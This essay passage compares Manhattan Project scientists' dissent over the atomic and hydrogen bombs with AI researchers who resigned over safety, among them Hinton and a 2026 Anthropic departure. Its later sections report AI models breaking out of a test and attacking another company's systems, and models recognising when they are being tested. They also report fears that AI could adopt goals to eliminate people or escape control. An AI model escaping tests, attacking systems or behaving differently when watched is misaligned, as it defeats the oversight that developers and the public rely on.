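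They also had to argue through people who disagreed with them. Compton ran their laboratory, forwarded their papers with his own comments and sat on the panel that judged the report. Groves then controlled the route to Stimson. Rabinowitch remembered "a kind of soundproof wall" around the scientists. He said they could write to Washington or go there and talk to somebody, but they never got a reaction. The Franck committee's report carried a printed warning about the Espionage Act, and the committee could not take its case to newspapers or Congress. AI employees, by contrast, have been able to publish open letters.

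Even so, the proposal would probably have failed even with better channels. Byrnes heard Szilard in person, Stimson received Harrison's summary and Bard made a similar case from inside the government, all without effect. Officials already regarded the bomb as a weapon they would use. In March 1945 Groves told the under secretary of war that any "flinching" would make a complete mess of things, including the reputations of everyone who had authorised the project. The two men agreed that Germany's defeat "would remove the race element from the picture" but not the need to go ahead.

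Disagreement among the scientists made it easier for officials to carry on. The four most senior physicists Stimson had consulted supported military use, and none of the protesters could offer him a tested plan for a demonstration. In his memoirs, Teller wrote that the scientists should have worked out how to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo and sent the details to Truman. A detailed plan might have made the idea harder to dismiss, though officials who feared a dud could still have refused.

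The Met Lab scientists also had very little leverage. Their main work was finished, which gave them time to protest but meant they could not have stopped the bomb by refusing to work. The Los Alamos scientists might have delayed it, at least for a while, but the petition never circulated properly there.

### The scientists' movement after the war

Rabinowitch told his family about his war work on the day the radio announced the bombing of Hiroshima. His son Alex, commenting on an article about the report, recalled that this was the only time he saw his father cry. Within weeks, Rabinowitch and his colleagues could say in public much of what they had written in secret. About 90% of the Met Lab's scientists joined a new group, the Atomic Scientists of Chicago, according to Eilbert. Rabinowitch helped found its journal, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and edited it until his death in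 1973. In October 1945, he and John Simpson, one of the younger physicists from the wartime discussions, argued in *Life* magazine that scientists had a moral obligation to warn the public about nuclear weapons.

Scientists at Los Alamos and Oak Ridge formed similar groups. Congress was considering the May-Johnson bill, which many scientists thought would leave the military in control of atomic energy, so the Chicago group campaigned for a rival bill by Senator Brien McMahon that would put civilians in charge. As part of the campaign, Rabinowitch asked the Army in January 1946 to declassify the Franck Report, which had failed to persuade anyone in June 1945. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, quotes an officer who believed that the scientists wanted to show they had recognised the political problems before the bombs fell.

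The Army released the Franck Report after censors removed several sentences that had no technical content, including one in which the committee said that a surprise attack might destroy the chances of an international agreement. They blacked out another so heavily that Wellerstein could not read it until he found an original copy in 2014. As far as he can make out, the committee wrote that other nations might "regard us as a nascent Germany". The *Bulletin* published the censored text in May 1946. Kutchesfahani (2020), in *Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan*, calls the report the seminal document on nuclear arms control.

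Truman signed an amended version of McMahon's bill that August, and a civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over the Army's plants and laboratories at the start of 1947. This was the movement's clearest success. Scientists could now lobby Congress and write for newspapers, and those who had disagreed about Hiroshima could still agree that generals should not run nuclear research. But the law also imposed strict secrecy and cut off most nuclear cooperation, even with Britain. The commission went on building bombs, and the great powers never agreed on the international control that the Franck committee had wanted most.

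## "Technically sweet" work, from the hydrogen bomb to Geoffrey Hinton

The new Atomic Energy Commission soon had to decide whether to build a bomb hundreds of times more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb. In October 1949 its scientific advisers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against it. Within two years much of the scientists' opposition had collapsed. Oppenheimer later explained the change by saying that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". Writers now quote this to explain why AI researchers build systems they fear. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, used to quote it about himself.

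### The remark in its setting

Oppenheimer was defending himself when he used the phrase "technically sweet." The Atomic Energy Commission had suspended his security clearance in December 1953, and it revoked the clearance after a four-week closed hearing the next spring, according to the Department of Energy's *J. Robert Oppenheimer Personnel Hearings Transcripts*. The charges covered his old Communist associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

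Oppenheimer added that scientists argue about what to do with such a thing only after they have made it work. He said this had happened with the atomic bomb, which he did not think anybody had opposed making. He stated this as a general rule, but he was using it to explain a particular change of mind. In a remark that most people who quote him leave out, he said he could hardly imagine that his committee's advice in 1949 would have had the same tone if its members had known what they learned by early 1951.

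Later in the hearing, Oppenheimer said that the 1949 programme had been "a tortured thing" that made little technical sense, so one could argue that the country should not want the weapon even if it could have it. The 1951 programme, he said, was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that", which left only the military, political and humane problems of what to do with the bomb.

This explanation suited him, because his accusers suspected that he had obstructed the weapon for political reasons. An objection to a bad design, dropped once the design improved, would look harmless. He may still have believed the explanation, since it was hardly flattering.

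The remark is wrong as a general rule about scientists. The mathematician Y Cooper cites Lise Meitner's refusal as a counterexample in Scientific American's *This Year's Nobel Prizes Are a Warning about AI*. It is harder to say whether the remark is true of the hydrogen bomb.

### What was wrong with the 1949 design

A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusing light nuclei instead of splitting heavy ones. The usual fuels are deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei repel each other, so the fuel has to reach tens of millions of degrees before they collide hard enough to fuse. In 1949, the only practical way to heat it that much was with a fission bomb. Deuterium has no critical mass, so a designer can keep adding more without it igniting on its own.

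In the 1949 design, known as the Super, a fission bomb would ignite a mixture of deuterium and tritium, which would then ignite a much larger body of deuterium. Nobody knew whether the larger body would burn. Hot fuel radiates energy and expands, and if it loses heat faster than fusion replaces it, the reaction stops.

Extra tritium would help, but reactors make it with neutrons that could otherwise make plutonium. One neutron can produce either one tritium atom, with a mass of 3, or one plutonium atom, with a mass of 239. Making a kilogram of tritium therefore means making about 80 fewer kilograms of plutonium, enough for 13 Nagasaki-type bombs.

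The Commission's General Advisory Committee (1949) saw no way to settle the matter without building the weapon and setting it off. Many tests might be necessary, and the committee could not tell whether the Super would destroy more area per dollar than ordinary atomic bombs. It considered the design poor but thought that "an imaginative and concerted attack on the problem" had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years.

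### The advice against it

The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb that August. Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, lobbied for a hydrogen bomb in response. The Commission asked its advisers whether to start an all-out effort, and eight of the nine met in Washington on 29 and 30 October. The ninth, Glenn Seaborg, who had signed the Franck Report four years earlier, was in Europe. He had written beforehand that he deplored the prospect but could not conclude that the country should hold back.

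The eight supported other work on nuclear weapons. In the same report, they asked for more fissile material, more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield, and a project to "boost" fission bombs with a little fusion fuel. But none of them would endorse a high-priority programme for the Super. They wrote that their reasons came "in large part" from its technical nature, but the reasons they gave in two signed annexes were mostly moral and political.

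Oppenheimer and five others signed the majority annex, which James Conant had drafted. They wrote that the bomb might become "a weapon of genocide", because there was no limit to its power and using it would mean deciding to slaughter a vast number of civilians. "We believe a super bomb should never be produced," they concluded. They also rejected the argument that the United States had to race the Soviets. An American programme would not deter a Soviet one, they wrote, and if the Soviets used such a weapon, the large American stock of atomic bombs would be a comparably effective reply. Oppenheimer had told his staff in 1945 that the world needed to see the atomic bomb, but the annex said mankind would be "far better off not to have a demonstration" of the super bomb until world opinion changed.

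Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a separate annex in stronger language. They called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light." They wanted the president to tell the world that it was wrong on ethical principles to begin developing it, and to invite other nations to join a pledge not to build it. They thought other countries could probably detect a test even without inspectors.

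They used stronger moral language than the majority but wanted a weaker commitment. The majority wanted an unqualified promise not to develop the weapon, while the minority, according to the main report, wanted to make the promise conditional on the Soviet response. This difference became important when the government went ahead with the weapon.

At the 1954 hearing, Oppenheimer played down what he had signed. Time's *THE OPPENHEIMER CASE* reproduces the exchange. Asked whether the annex had opposed the Super at any time, he said the committee had made clear to the Commission that this "could not be an unqualified and permanent opposition". He may have said so in discussion, but he had written the main report, and he used the word "unqualified" there for the majority's position. The line about waiting for world opinion to change partly supports him, though it directly follows the sentence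 saying that nobody should ever produce the bomb.

### From Truman's order to the first test

Most of the commissioners agreed with their advisers, but President Truman did not. According to the Commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, the final meeting lasted only seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, was told they could, and decided to go ahead. He publicly directed the Commission to continue work on "all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, an online account of the case, dates the order to 31 January 1950. None of the eight advisers resigned in protest.

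The Super still had technical problems after the order. During 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his colleagues calculated that it would need far more tritium than Teller had assumed. That summer Ulam and Fermi found that the deuterium would probably not keep burning even if it ignited.

Ulam and Teller found the solution early in 1951. Ulam suggested using a fission bomb to compress a separate package of fusion fuel before igniting it. Teller saw that the bomb's X-rays would do this better than its shock wave, because they travel ahead of the blast and can squeeze the package from all sides. Nuclei in compressed fuel are closer together, so they collide more often and more of them fuse before the fuel flies apart. The dense fuel also traps more of the radiation that had drained heat from the old design.

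That June, Oppenheimer chaired a meeting in Princeton where the government's advisers and weapon designers reviewed the new idea and agreed to pursue it. On 1 November 1952 the United States tested it in the Pacific. The explosion equalled about 10 million tons of TNT, making it roughly 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

### Whether elegance changed their minds

The hydrogen bomb is a better test of Oppenheimer's remark than the atomic bomb because the design improved while the danger stayed the same. The annexes' warnings about genocide and unlimited power were as true in 1951 as in 1949. If the scientists objected to the ugly design and accepted the beautiful one, its beauty may have changed their minds.

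The dates fit Oppenheimer much better than they fit two of his colleagues:

| Scientist | Position in 1949 | When he began to help | The design at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrico Fermi | Called the weapon evil "in any light" | Summer 1950 | Failing |
| Hans Bethe | Refused to join Teller | After the Korean War began in June 1950 | Failing |
| J. Robert Oppenheimer | Signed the statement that nobody should ever produce it | Backed the programme in June 1951 | The Teller-Ulam idea, a few months old |

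Fermi went to work on the Super when it was least attractive, and his own calculations made it look worse. He said at the 1954 hearing that he had thought it would be easier to outlaw a weapon that did not yet exist, and that if the attempt failed, the country should go ahead "with considerable regret". This is close to the conditional promise that he and Rabi had favoured in 1949. But Truman never made the offer to the Soviets, so Fermi's condition for going ahead, a failed attempt at a ban, had not been met.

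Three other events might explain why the scientists dropped their opposition. The Soviet atomic test is the least convincing explanation, because it happened two months before the committee met and its members took it into account. It explains why Truman faced the decision, but not why his advisers later changed their minds. Truman's order probably mattered more. The advisers had told the government what they thought, and once an elected president had decided otherwise, many of them felt the question was settled. But Bethe went on refusing for months after the order, until the Korean War changed his mind.

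The new design made the work more interesting, but it also gave the scientists a better reason to fear a Soviet hydrogen bomb. If American physicists had found a practical way to build the weapon, Soviet physicists could presumably find it too. The advisers had written in 1949 that it was "by no means certain that the Russians will produce one within a decade", but that was much less reassuring after the spring of 1951. Oppenheimer emphasised the design's technical sweetness, but he would have had grounds to reconsider without it.

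His remark plausibly describes how he stopped arguing in 1951, but it does not explain well why the opposition as a whole collapsed, because part of it had already done so in 1950.

### Bethe's refusal and return

Bethe left the clearest account of refusing to work on the hydrogen bomb and then joining the project. In October 1949 Teller came to Cornell University and asked him to work on the bomb, then known as the Super. Bethe told the 1954 hearing that Teller's technical ideas had impressed him and that he felt badly torn. He then talked it over with his friend Victor Weisskopf, who described what a war with hydrogen bombs would be like. They agreed that even if the United States won, the world afterwards would not be the one they wanted to preserve. Bethe telephoned Teller and declined.

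He also opposed the bomb in public. A few days after Truman's order, he and eleven other physicists urged the United States to promise never to use the weapon first. In the spring he wrote an article against it for *Scientific American*. The Commission objected to some technical passages and had 3,000 copies of the issue burned.

Then North Korea invaded the South. Bethe told The New York Times in 1968 that this was the first time he had seen a direct confrontation with the Communists, and that the Cold War had looked about to turn hot. He thought somebody else would work on the bomb if he did not, and that at Los Alamos he "might still be a force for disarmament". At first he also hoped to find that the bomb was impossible to build. He began to help with the calculations, and in 1952 he spent about eight months at the laboratory working on the new design. He said, "Sometimes I wish I were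 a more consistent idealist."

Bethe felt the appeal of the physics. He once wrote that the Teller-Ulam idea had surprised him about as much as the discovery of fission had surprised physicists in 1939. But the reasons he gave for returning were a threat, his own replaceability and the hope of having influence, not curiosity. AI researchers give similar reasons today. Bethe did gain influence as a government adviser, and he argued effectively for the 1963 treaty that ended American, Soviet and British nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

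In 1995, fifty years after Hiroshima, Bethe called on scientists in all countries to "cease and desist" from developing, improving and manufacturing nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. He wrote that whether or not governments agreed to stop, individual scientists could influence the outcome "by withholding their skills". He had briefly withheld his own in 1949. Because the Cold War was over, he could make this appeal without condemning his decision to return, and he did not say that he should have kept refusing.

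### Hinton and the sweetness of discovery

Geoffrey Hinton has spent most of his career on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of many connections between simple units. In 1986 he and two colleagues popularised backpropagation, a way to calculate how much each connection contributed to an error. For many years after that, most AI researchers thought neural networks had little future. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students built a network that won a major image-recognition contest, and Google bought their small company the next year for $44 million.

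In 2015 The New Yorker described a conversation between Hinton and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had written a book on the dangers of superintelligence. Hinton said he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet."

The reporter heard an echo of Oppenheimer, which was probably deliberate. Hinton told The New York Times in 2023 that he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's line about technically sweet things when people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous. The newspaper added that he had stopped saying it.

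Hinton announced that he was leaving Google in the same interview, on 1 May 2023. He had once thought that AI as capable as people was 30 to 50 years away or more. By that spring he thought it might be less than 20, and he wanted to talk about the dangers without considering how his words affected Google. He was not protesting against the company, which he said had acted very responsibly. He was also 75, and told MIT Technology Review that he was getting too old for detailed technical work. He might have retired at about that time anyway, so his departure is weaker evidence of a moral decision than Rotblat's.

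Hinton told The New York Times that a part of him regretted his life's work, but that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it. In October 2024, after winning the Nobel Prize in Physics, he told reporters that his regret was about something he would do again in the same circumstances but which might turn out badly. He distinguished this from guilt about doing something you knew you should not do. Feynman blamed himself for failing to think again when the circumstances changed, whereas Hinton did think again and does not believe that he chose wrongly with what he knew at the time.

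### What Hinton wants now

Hinton's public warnings have become more urgent since he left. In December 2024 he estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI would cause human extinction within three decades. In 2025 he suggested that anyone who wanted to know what life is like for a species that is not the most intelligent should "ask a chicken". That October he signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

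On 16 September 2026 Hinton addressed a briefing for US senators. His central worry is that, even if nobody misuses AI, a system pursuing a goal people gave it may adopt subgoals that "cause it to want to get rid of people", as Ma reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (2026). In October he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. The next month he said that people might have done better not to invent AI. He also warned that it could cause a major incident in 2026 or 2027, perhaps by temporarily knocking out power or financial systems, as Booth reported in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton* (2026).

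Hinton does not conclude that all researchers should stop. In an interview on 6 October, summarised in the Chinese outlet Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he said that AI would not stop because it is already too valuable in science, medicine and education, and too much money depends on it. He wanted companies to prove that a frontier system is safe before releasing it, as drug companies must with new medicines, and thought there might be only a year or two left to prepare. Nor has he condemned people for staying at AI companies. In November he was pleased that Anthropic was warning about the dangers of its own technology, as Kennedy reported in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (2026).

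A person can wish that nobody had started something and still think that nobody can now stop it. Hinton's support for a ban on superintelligence is harder to reconcile with his view that AI development will not stop. He may mean that useful AI will keep improving whatever happens, but that governments could still forbid the most dangerous kind.

Hinton also still does research. According to Huxiu, he recently discussed a 30-year-old idea for an algorithm with GPT, OpenAI's model. Within minutes it had designed an experiment, run the code and returned results, work that would once have taken about a week.

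### Three claims about curiosity

People who apply Oppenheimer's remark to AI tend to conflate three claims: that curiosity motivates AI researchers, that it outweighs the fears they express, and that it explains why they stay in their jobs.

There is good evidence that curiosity motivates at least some AI researchers. Hinton said so in 2015, and his behaviour is consistent with it. He worked on neural networks for decades when they were unfashionable, and he is still testing old ideas at 78, although he does not need another salary or prize. Steven Levy, who visited OpenAI for *Wired* in 2023, found that building human-level AI seemed to excite its researchers more than making it safe did. One scientist's example and one reporter's impression cannot show how common the motive is, but a field full of hard problems very likely attracts curious people.

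Showing that curiosity outweighs AI researchers' fears would require an example of a researcher who believes the danger is serious, could stop without losing much, and continues because the work is interesting. Hinton in 2015 comes closest, since he expected governments to abuse AI and named discovery as his real reason for continuing. But he was not then worried that AI would soon escape human control, and he told Bostrom that he did not expect human-level AI before 2070. He left Google within months of coming to believe that it was much closer.

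Hinton's curiosity had limits before that, too. In the 1980s he moved from the United States to Canada partly because he disapproved of military funding for AI. His objection affected who funded his research, but he continued doing it. His recent experiments with GPT do not settle the matter either, since he may reasonably think that one retired scientist's project adds little to the danger.

The evidence is weakest for the claim that curiosity explains why researchers stay. Those who stay would have to be more curious than those who leave, or have more interesting work, and nobody seems to have measured either. Hinton was still curious about the work when he left. Cooper's essay in Scientific American gives two other examples: Ed Newton-Rex, who led the music-generation team at Stability AI, and Suchir Balaji, a researcher at OpenAI. Both resigned because they objected to training AI on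 copyrighted work, and there is no sign that either found his job dull. Researchers may also stay for the pay, out of loyalty to colleagues, because they accept the race argument, or because they think they can make the technology safer.

Cooper nevertheless thinks that a remark of Rotblat's describes the prevailing attitude in AI research. Rotblat said the work "becomes an addiction", in which people carry on for the sake of producing a gadget and find a justification afterwards. Cooper knows the field first-hand from studying the mathematics of neural networks, but offers no survey or interviews to support the comparison. If Rotblat was right that the justification comes afterwards, asking researchers for their reasons would not settle the matter, because a justification invented later can sound just like a motive. Bethe and Oppenheimer explained themselves years later, and Oppenheimer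 did so with his career at stake. Better evidence comes from statements that researchers write while they are still deciding, as Teller did when he refused to circulate Szilard's petition.

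## Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the colleagues who stayed

Jacob Coxon gave his reasons for leaving Anthropic on the day he resigned in September 2026, so he had far less time than Bethe or Oppenheimer to improve them in hindsight. He was a 27-year-old British researcher who had studied mathematics. He worked on pretraining, the main stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous amount of text. He accused both Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". Within a day, two senior colleagues at Anthropic agreed in public that AI could kill everyone, and both kept their jobs.

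### The post and its charges

Coxon published his resignation on X on the evening of Tuesday 8 September, US time. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) and *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) date it to Monday, but the Associated Press report, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), gives Tuesday. A copy of the post in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) is timestamped 12:04 a.m. on 9 September. That is probably universal time, which would make it 5:04 p.m. on Tuesday in California.

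Coxon wrote seven short posts, which Revkin (2026) reproduced the same night in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes." Anthropic's staff, in his view, did understand the danger, but "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". Coxon rejected this race argument. He called entering the race a "hubristic gamble" that a private company should not take, and he thought anyone who tried to solve alignment at top speed should first be extraordinarily confident that there was no better way.

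That summer, OpenAI models had broken out of a test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Coxon thought such warning shots had made it easier for American companies to agree on a slower pace, and that preventing a global race might also require a temporary ban on making AI more capable. He ended by asking other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or demand different conditions.

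### What had changed for Coxon

*New York* magazine interviewed Coxon and seven other former AI employees that October. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, a summary by the Chinese blog 不懂经 (2026), reports him saying that the job had at first felt much like any other mathematical research. He knew the industry was important but thought he could leave the philosophy and strategy to other people.

By the time Coxon left, he was looking at what Anthropic expected its next round of training to produce. He thought that model might frighten him, and that if it did not, the one after it would. Researchers still had to give the models ideas and supervise them closely, but Coxon expected a later model to have ideas as good as theirs, so that a researcher might only have to tell it to go and do good research.

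Coxon made up his mind to resign after a conversation with Anthropic's head of research about the coming year. As he remembered it, some of the people involved no longer expected governments to regulate AI in time, and they had even less hope of international cooperation. He had always assumed that all of society would take superintelligence seriously once it was near. He decided that he did not want to take part and that he would probably tell people why he was leaving. He had no idea what he would do next.

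He gave similar reasons elsewhere. In NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026), he said that AI systems were improving very quickly and that nobody yet knew how to control them safely. He told The Wall Street Journal that people could lose effective control by the end of 2027, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*.

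Coxon said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his breaking point was the pressure to win combined with the growing difficulty of monitoring the models. He said it was now "just a daily fact" that models knew when researchers were testing them. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, developers can learn little from the test about how it will behave elsewhere.

Rotblat left Los Alamos after learning that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. When Coxon resigned, Anthropic's rivals were still racing. He left because he no longer believed that anyone would stop the race in time, and he rejected the argument that this was a reason to try to win it.

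### What critics said about him

Some critics thought Coxon had not been at Anthropic long enough to judge it. The political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that Coxon could reach such a firm conclusion "after six weeks on the job". That figure is probably wrong, because Coxon told Axios that he had been there for four months, which fits the May starting date that 不懂经 gives. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, cites a report that Coxon joined in July. Whichever date is right, Coxon had spent most of his "three years" at OpenAI, which readers could not have known from his post.

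Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, raised a more serious problem in Fortune (2026). He said that Coxon had revealed only what was already public, and no "specific company wrongdoing". Coxon more or less conceded this when he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. But he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners".

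When Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, he probably meant that the race itself was irresponsible, however careful the people running it were. An outsider can judge that argument as well as an employee can. Coxon's inside knowledge mattered mainly for another claim, that people at these companies privately believed AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade.

Fortune also complained that Coxon had not told the public what to do. The complaint is only partly fair, because he had mentioned agreements to slow down and a temporary ban. But he gave no details of either, and he addressed his main appeal to other researchers.

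### Two colleagues who agreed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, confirmed Coxon's claim about private beliefs. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and he put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to find one.

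The 10% is a personal judgement, not the result of an experiment or calculation, but it is not unusual in the field. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, and at 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Coxon's post had not changed Hubinger's mind. Newton notes that Hubinger had been issuing such warnings for years, and quotes him predicting in a 2022 talk that an AI that thought it could kill us would do so.

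Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, was speaking for himself when he wrote that concern increased with employees' seniority and that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior." He wrote that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and the fear of "less responsible" competitors.

When he described Anthropic, Coxon had mentioned only the fear of competitors. That fear could justify building a dangerous technology if Anthropic really is more careful than its rivals, whereas commercial pressure only explains why a company builds one. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which reason dominates, because both lead a company to release strong models quickly. The commercial pressure was large when Coxon resigned, as Anthropic was reportedly preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

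### The case for staying

The best argument for Hubinger's decision starts from his admission that Anthropic has no plan. If companies are going to attempt superintelligence anyway, somebody has to work out how to align it, and that is much easier with access to the newest models. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so his departure slightly reduced Anthropic's ability to build what he feared, whereas Hubinger's would reduce its ability to make the same thing safe. Two people could therefore agree about the danger and reasonably make opposite choices. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, attributes the difference to Coxon rejecting the race argument and Hubinger accepting it. That may be true, but their jobs alone would be enough to explain it.

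Employees who stay can also influence their companies. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic leading a rebellion from within. There is some evidence that such pressure works. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking for tools to slow down automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training while they investigated their models' break-outs, partly because of the letter, according to Nolan. But on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

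Hubinger and Marks also made Coxon's warning more credible by staying. A company can dismiss a former employee as disgruntled, but it can hardly say that of the person who leads its alignment research. paddo thinks this is why Coxon's post reached 169 million views in five days, while Jan Leike's similar post about resigning from OpenAI in 2024 reached about six million.

Anthropic first responded by telling CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for companies to pace frontier AI development, which he said did not mean halting training or technical progress. He told CNN the next day that he and Coxon agreed on far more than they disagreed on.

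In paddo's opinion, Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That is a little harsh, since Amodei invited outside evaluators to watch, and people can hold a company to a public promise. Anthropic had also just hired METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, to investigate the incidents involving its own models. However, Anthropic would still set its own pace, and Coxon objected to any private company making that decision.

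More generally, the case for staying is hard to test because almost any news can be reconciled with it. Jeff Wu worked on alignment at OpenAI for part of his six years there, moved to Anthropic in 2024 and later left Anthropic too. He told *New York* that OpenAI emphasised the enormous benefits of AI and therefore played down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic emphasised the risks but needed to believe that its competitors were worse. In his account, both companies concluded that they should build a stronger model.

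The computer scientist Cal Newport does not believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, but he is angry with people who believe it and keep building these agents. His criticism is hardest for someone in Coxon's old job to answer. It applies less to safety researchers, though their work also helps a company release and sell its models.

### The OpenAI departures of 2024

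OpenAI's safety researchers had already tried to change their company from inside. Jan Leike and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, led its "superalignment" team, which worked on aligning AI systems much smarter than people. Both resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, forecasting AI progress, and quit in April 2024. That August he told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do anything a human can, and that only about 16 remained. He said the people who left had not coordinated. If his count is right, nearly half had left, whereas historians know of only one scientist who left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because Kokotajlo counted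 everyone who left, whatever their reasons.

Kokotajlo had tried persuasion first. He told *New York* that OpenAI's leaders were very good at listening to everyone's concerns, saying they agreed and then doing practically nothing. He compared the reasoning he kept hearing to running up a moral debt. The company would do dangerous work now to gain power and credibility, then use them for good later, for example by promoting regulation. It could keep putting off the good it had promised as long as competitors kept going.

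His experience counts against relying on influence from inside, though he is describing leaders who had disappointed him. The departures also left OpenAI with about half as many people working on the problem, as a defender of staying would predict.

Leaving OpenAI could be expensive, because the company asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement and let them keep their vested equity, the shares they had already earned, only if they signed. Kokotajlo refused. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recounts how he and other current and former employees complained publicly about such agreements in June 2024.

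By then OpenAI had backed down. After the terms became public in May, it said it would not take back anyone's vested equity, and it released most former employees from their promise to stay silent. Kokotajlo kept his shares. Coxon still owned OpenAI shares in 2026 when he accused the company of gambling with people's lives, which suggests that the threat of losing equity no longer had much force.

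OpenAI's working habits may have changed less. The NZ Herald reported that William Saunders, another safety researcher who left in 2024, told a reporter he had not signed up to release things, see what happened and fix them afterwards. David Robinson, who had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and overseen the safety reports for twelve model releases, made much the same complaint when he left in October 2026. He wrote in The Atlantic that he and his colleagues were rushing so much from one release to the next that they barely had time to consider deeper changes. He wanted AI companies to run like nuclear power stations (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*), which, when well run, do not let one person's mistake cause a disaster.

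### Other reasons for leaving

The eight people *New York* interviewed had worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind and had left in different years for different reasons. Some feared that people would lose control of AI, while others objected to military work. Pamela Mishkin, who had led economic research at OpenAI, was mainly concerned about jobs. She thought the safety debate had split between present harms, such as discrimination, and the distant possibility of extinction, and had neglected the economic shock that would come between them. She expected the transition to be painful and wanted to make it gentler.

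Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, left in 2024 and later founded AVERI, an organisation that audits AI companies. He did not think companies should audit themselves.

Two researchers who resigned in February 2026 also had different worries. Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, warned that "the world is in peril" and left to study poetry. A researcher leaving OpenAI that month worried that the technology could manipulate users in ways nobody yet knew how to understand or prevent (CNN, 2026).

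不懂经 concludes from the interviews that these people had known about the dangers all along, but that their trust in the companies and their leaders had changed. That fits Kokotajlo and Wu well. It fits Coxon less well, because he was also reacting to the models themselves, and it hardly fits someone who left because she could do her research better elsewhere.

The people who left also wanted different things from the companies. Coxon suggested a temporary ban, but a company could adopt the audits Brundage wanted or the safety engineering Robinson wanted and still build more powerful models. Their departures therefore don't all show support for stopping AI development.

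Interviews with eight people who agreed to talk to a magazine cannot show how common each reason is. People who left for better pay or more rest had little to gain from an interview about existential risk. The Los Alamos memoirs are similarly selective, but most are by people who stayed.

### What leaving costs

The price of leaving has varied a good deal, even among people who left for reasons of conscience:

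| | Joseph Rotblat, 1944 | Daniel Kokotajlo, 2024 | Jacob Coxon, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Money** | Had a university post to return to | Risked his vested shares, but kept them | Gave up his first Anthropic shares and kept his OpenAI shares |
| **Reputation** | Security officers suspected him of spying | A researcher told him he was now nobody | Critics called him inexperienced |
| **Freedom to speak** | Security officers forbade him to give his reason | Refused to sign a promise of silence | Published his reasons the same day |
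| **Work afterwards** | Physics in Liverpool, then medicine | Forecasting and public advocacy | Said he was leaving the industry |

Coxon did give up money by leaving, but less than some headlines implied. Anthropic employees receive their first shares after six months, and he left two months before that. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". A sceptic could reply that he still had a stake in OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, but he had attacked OpenAI in the same post.

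Shares can make leaving easier or harder. An employee who is still waiting to receive them has a strong reason to stay a few more months. One who has held them for years may be rich enough never to need another job, and gives up only future earnings by leaving. Axios points out that most earlier researchers who resigned over safety did so after years of work, presumably with their shares secure.

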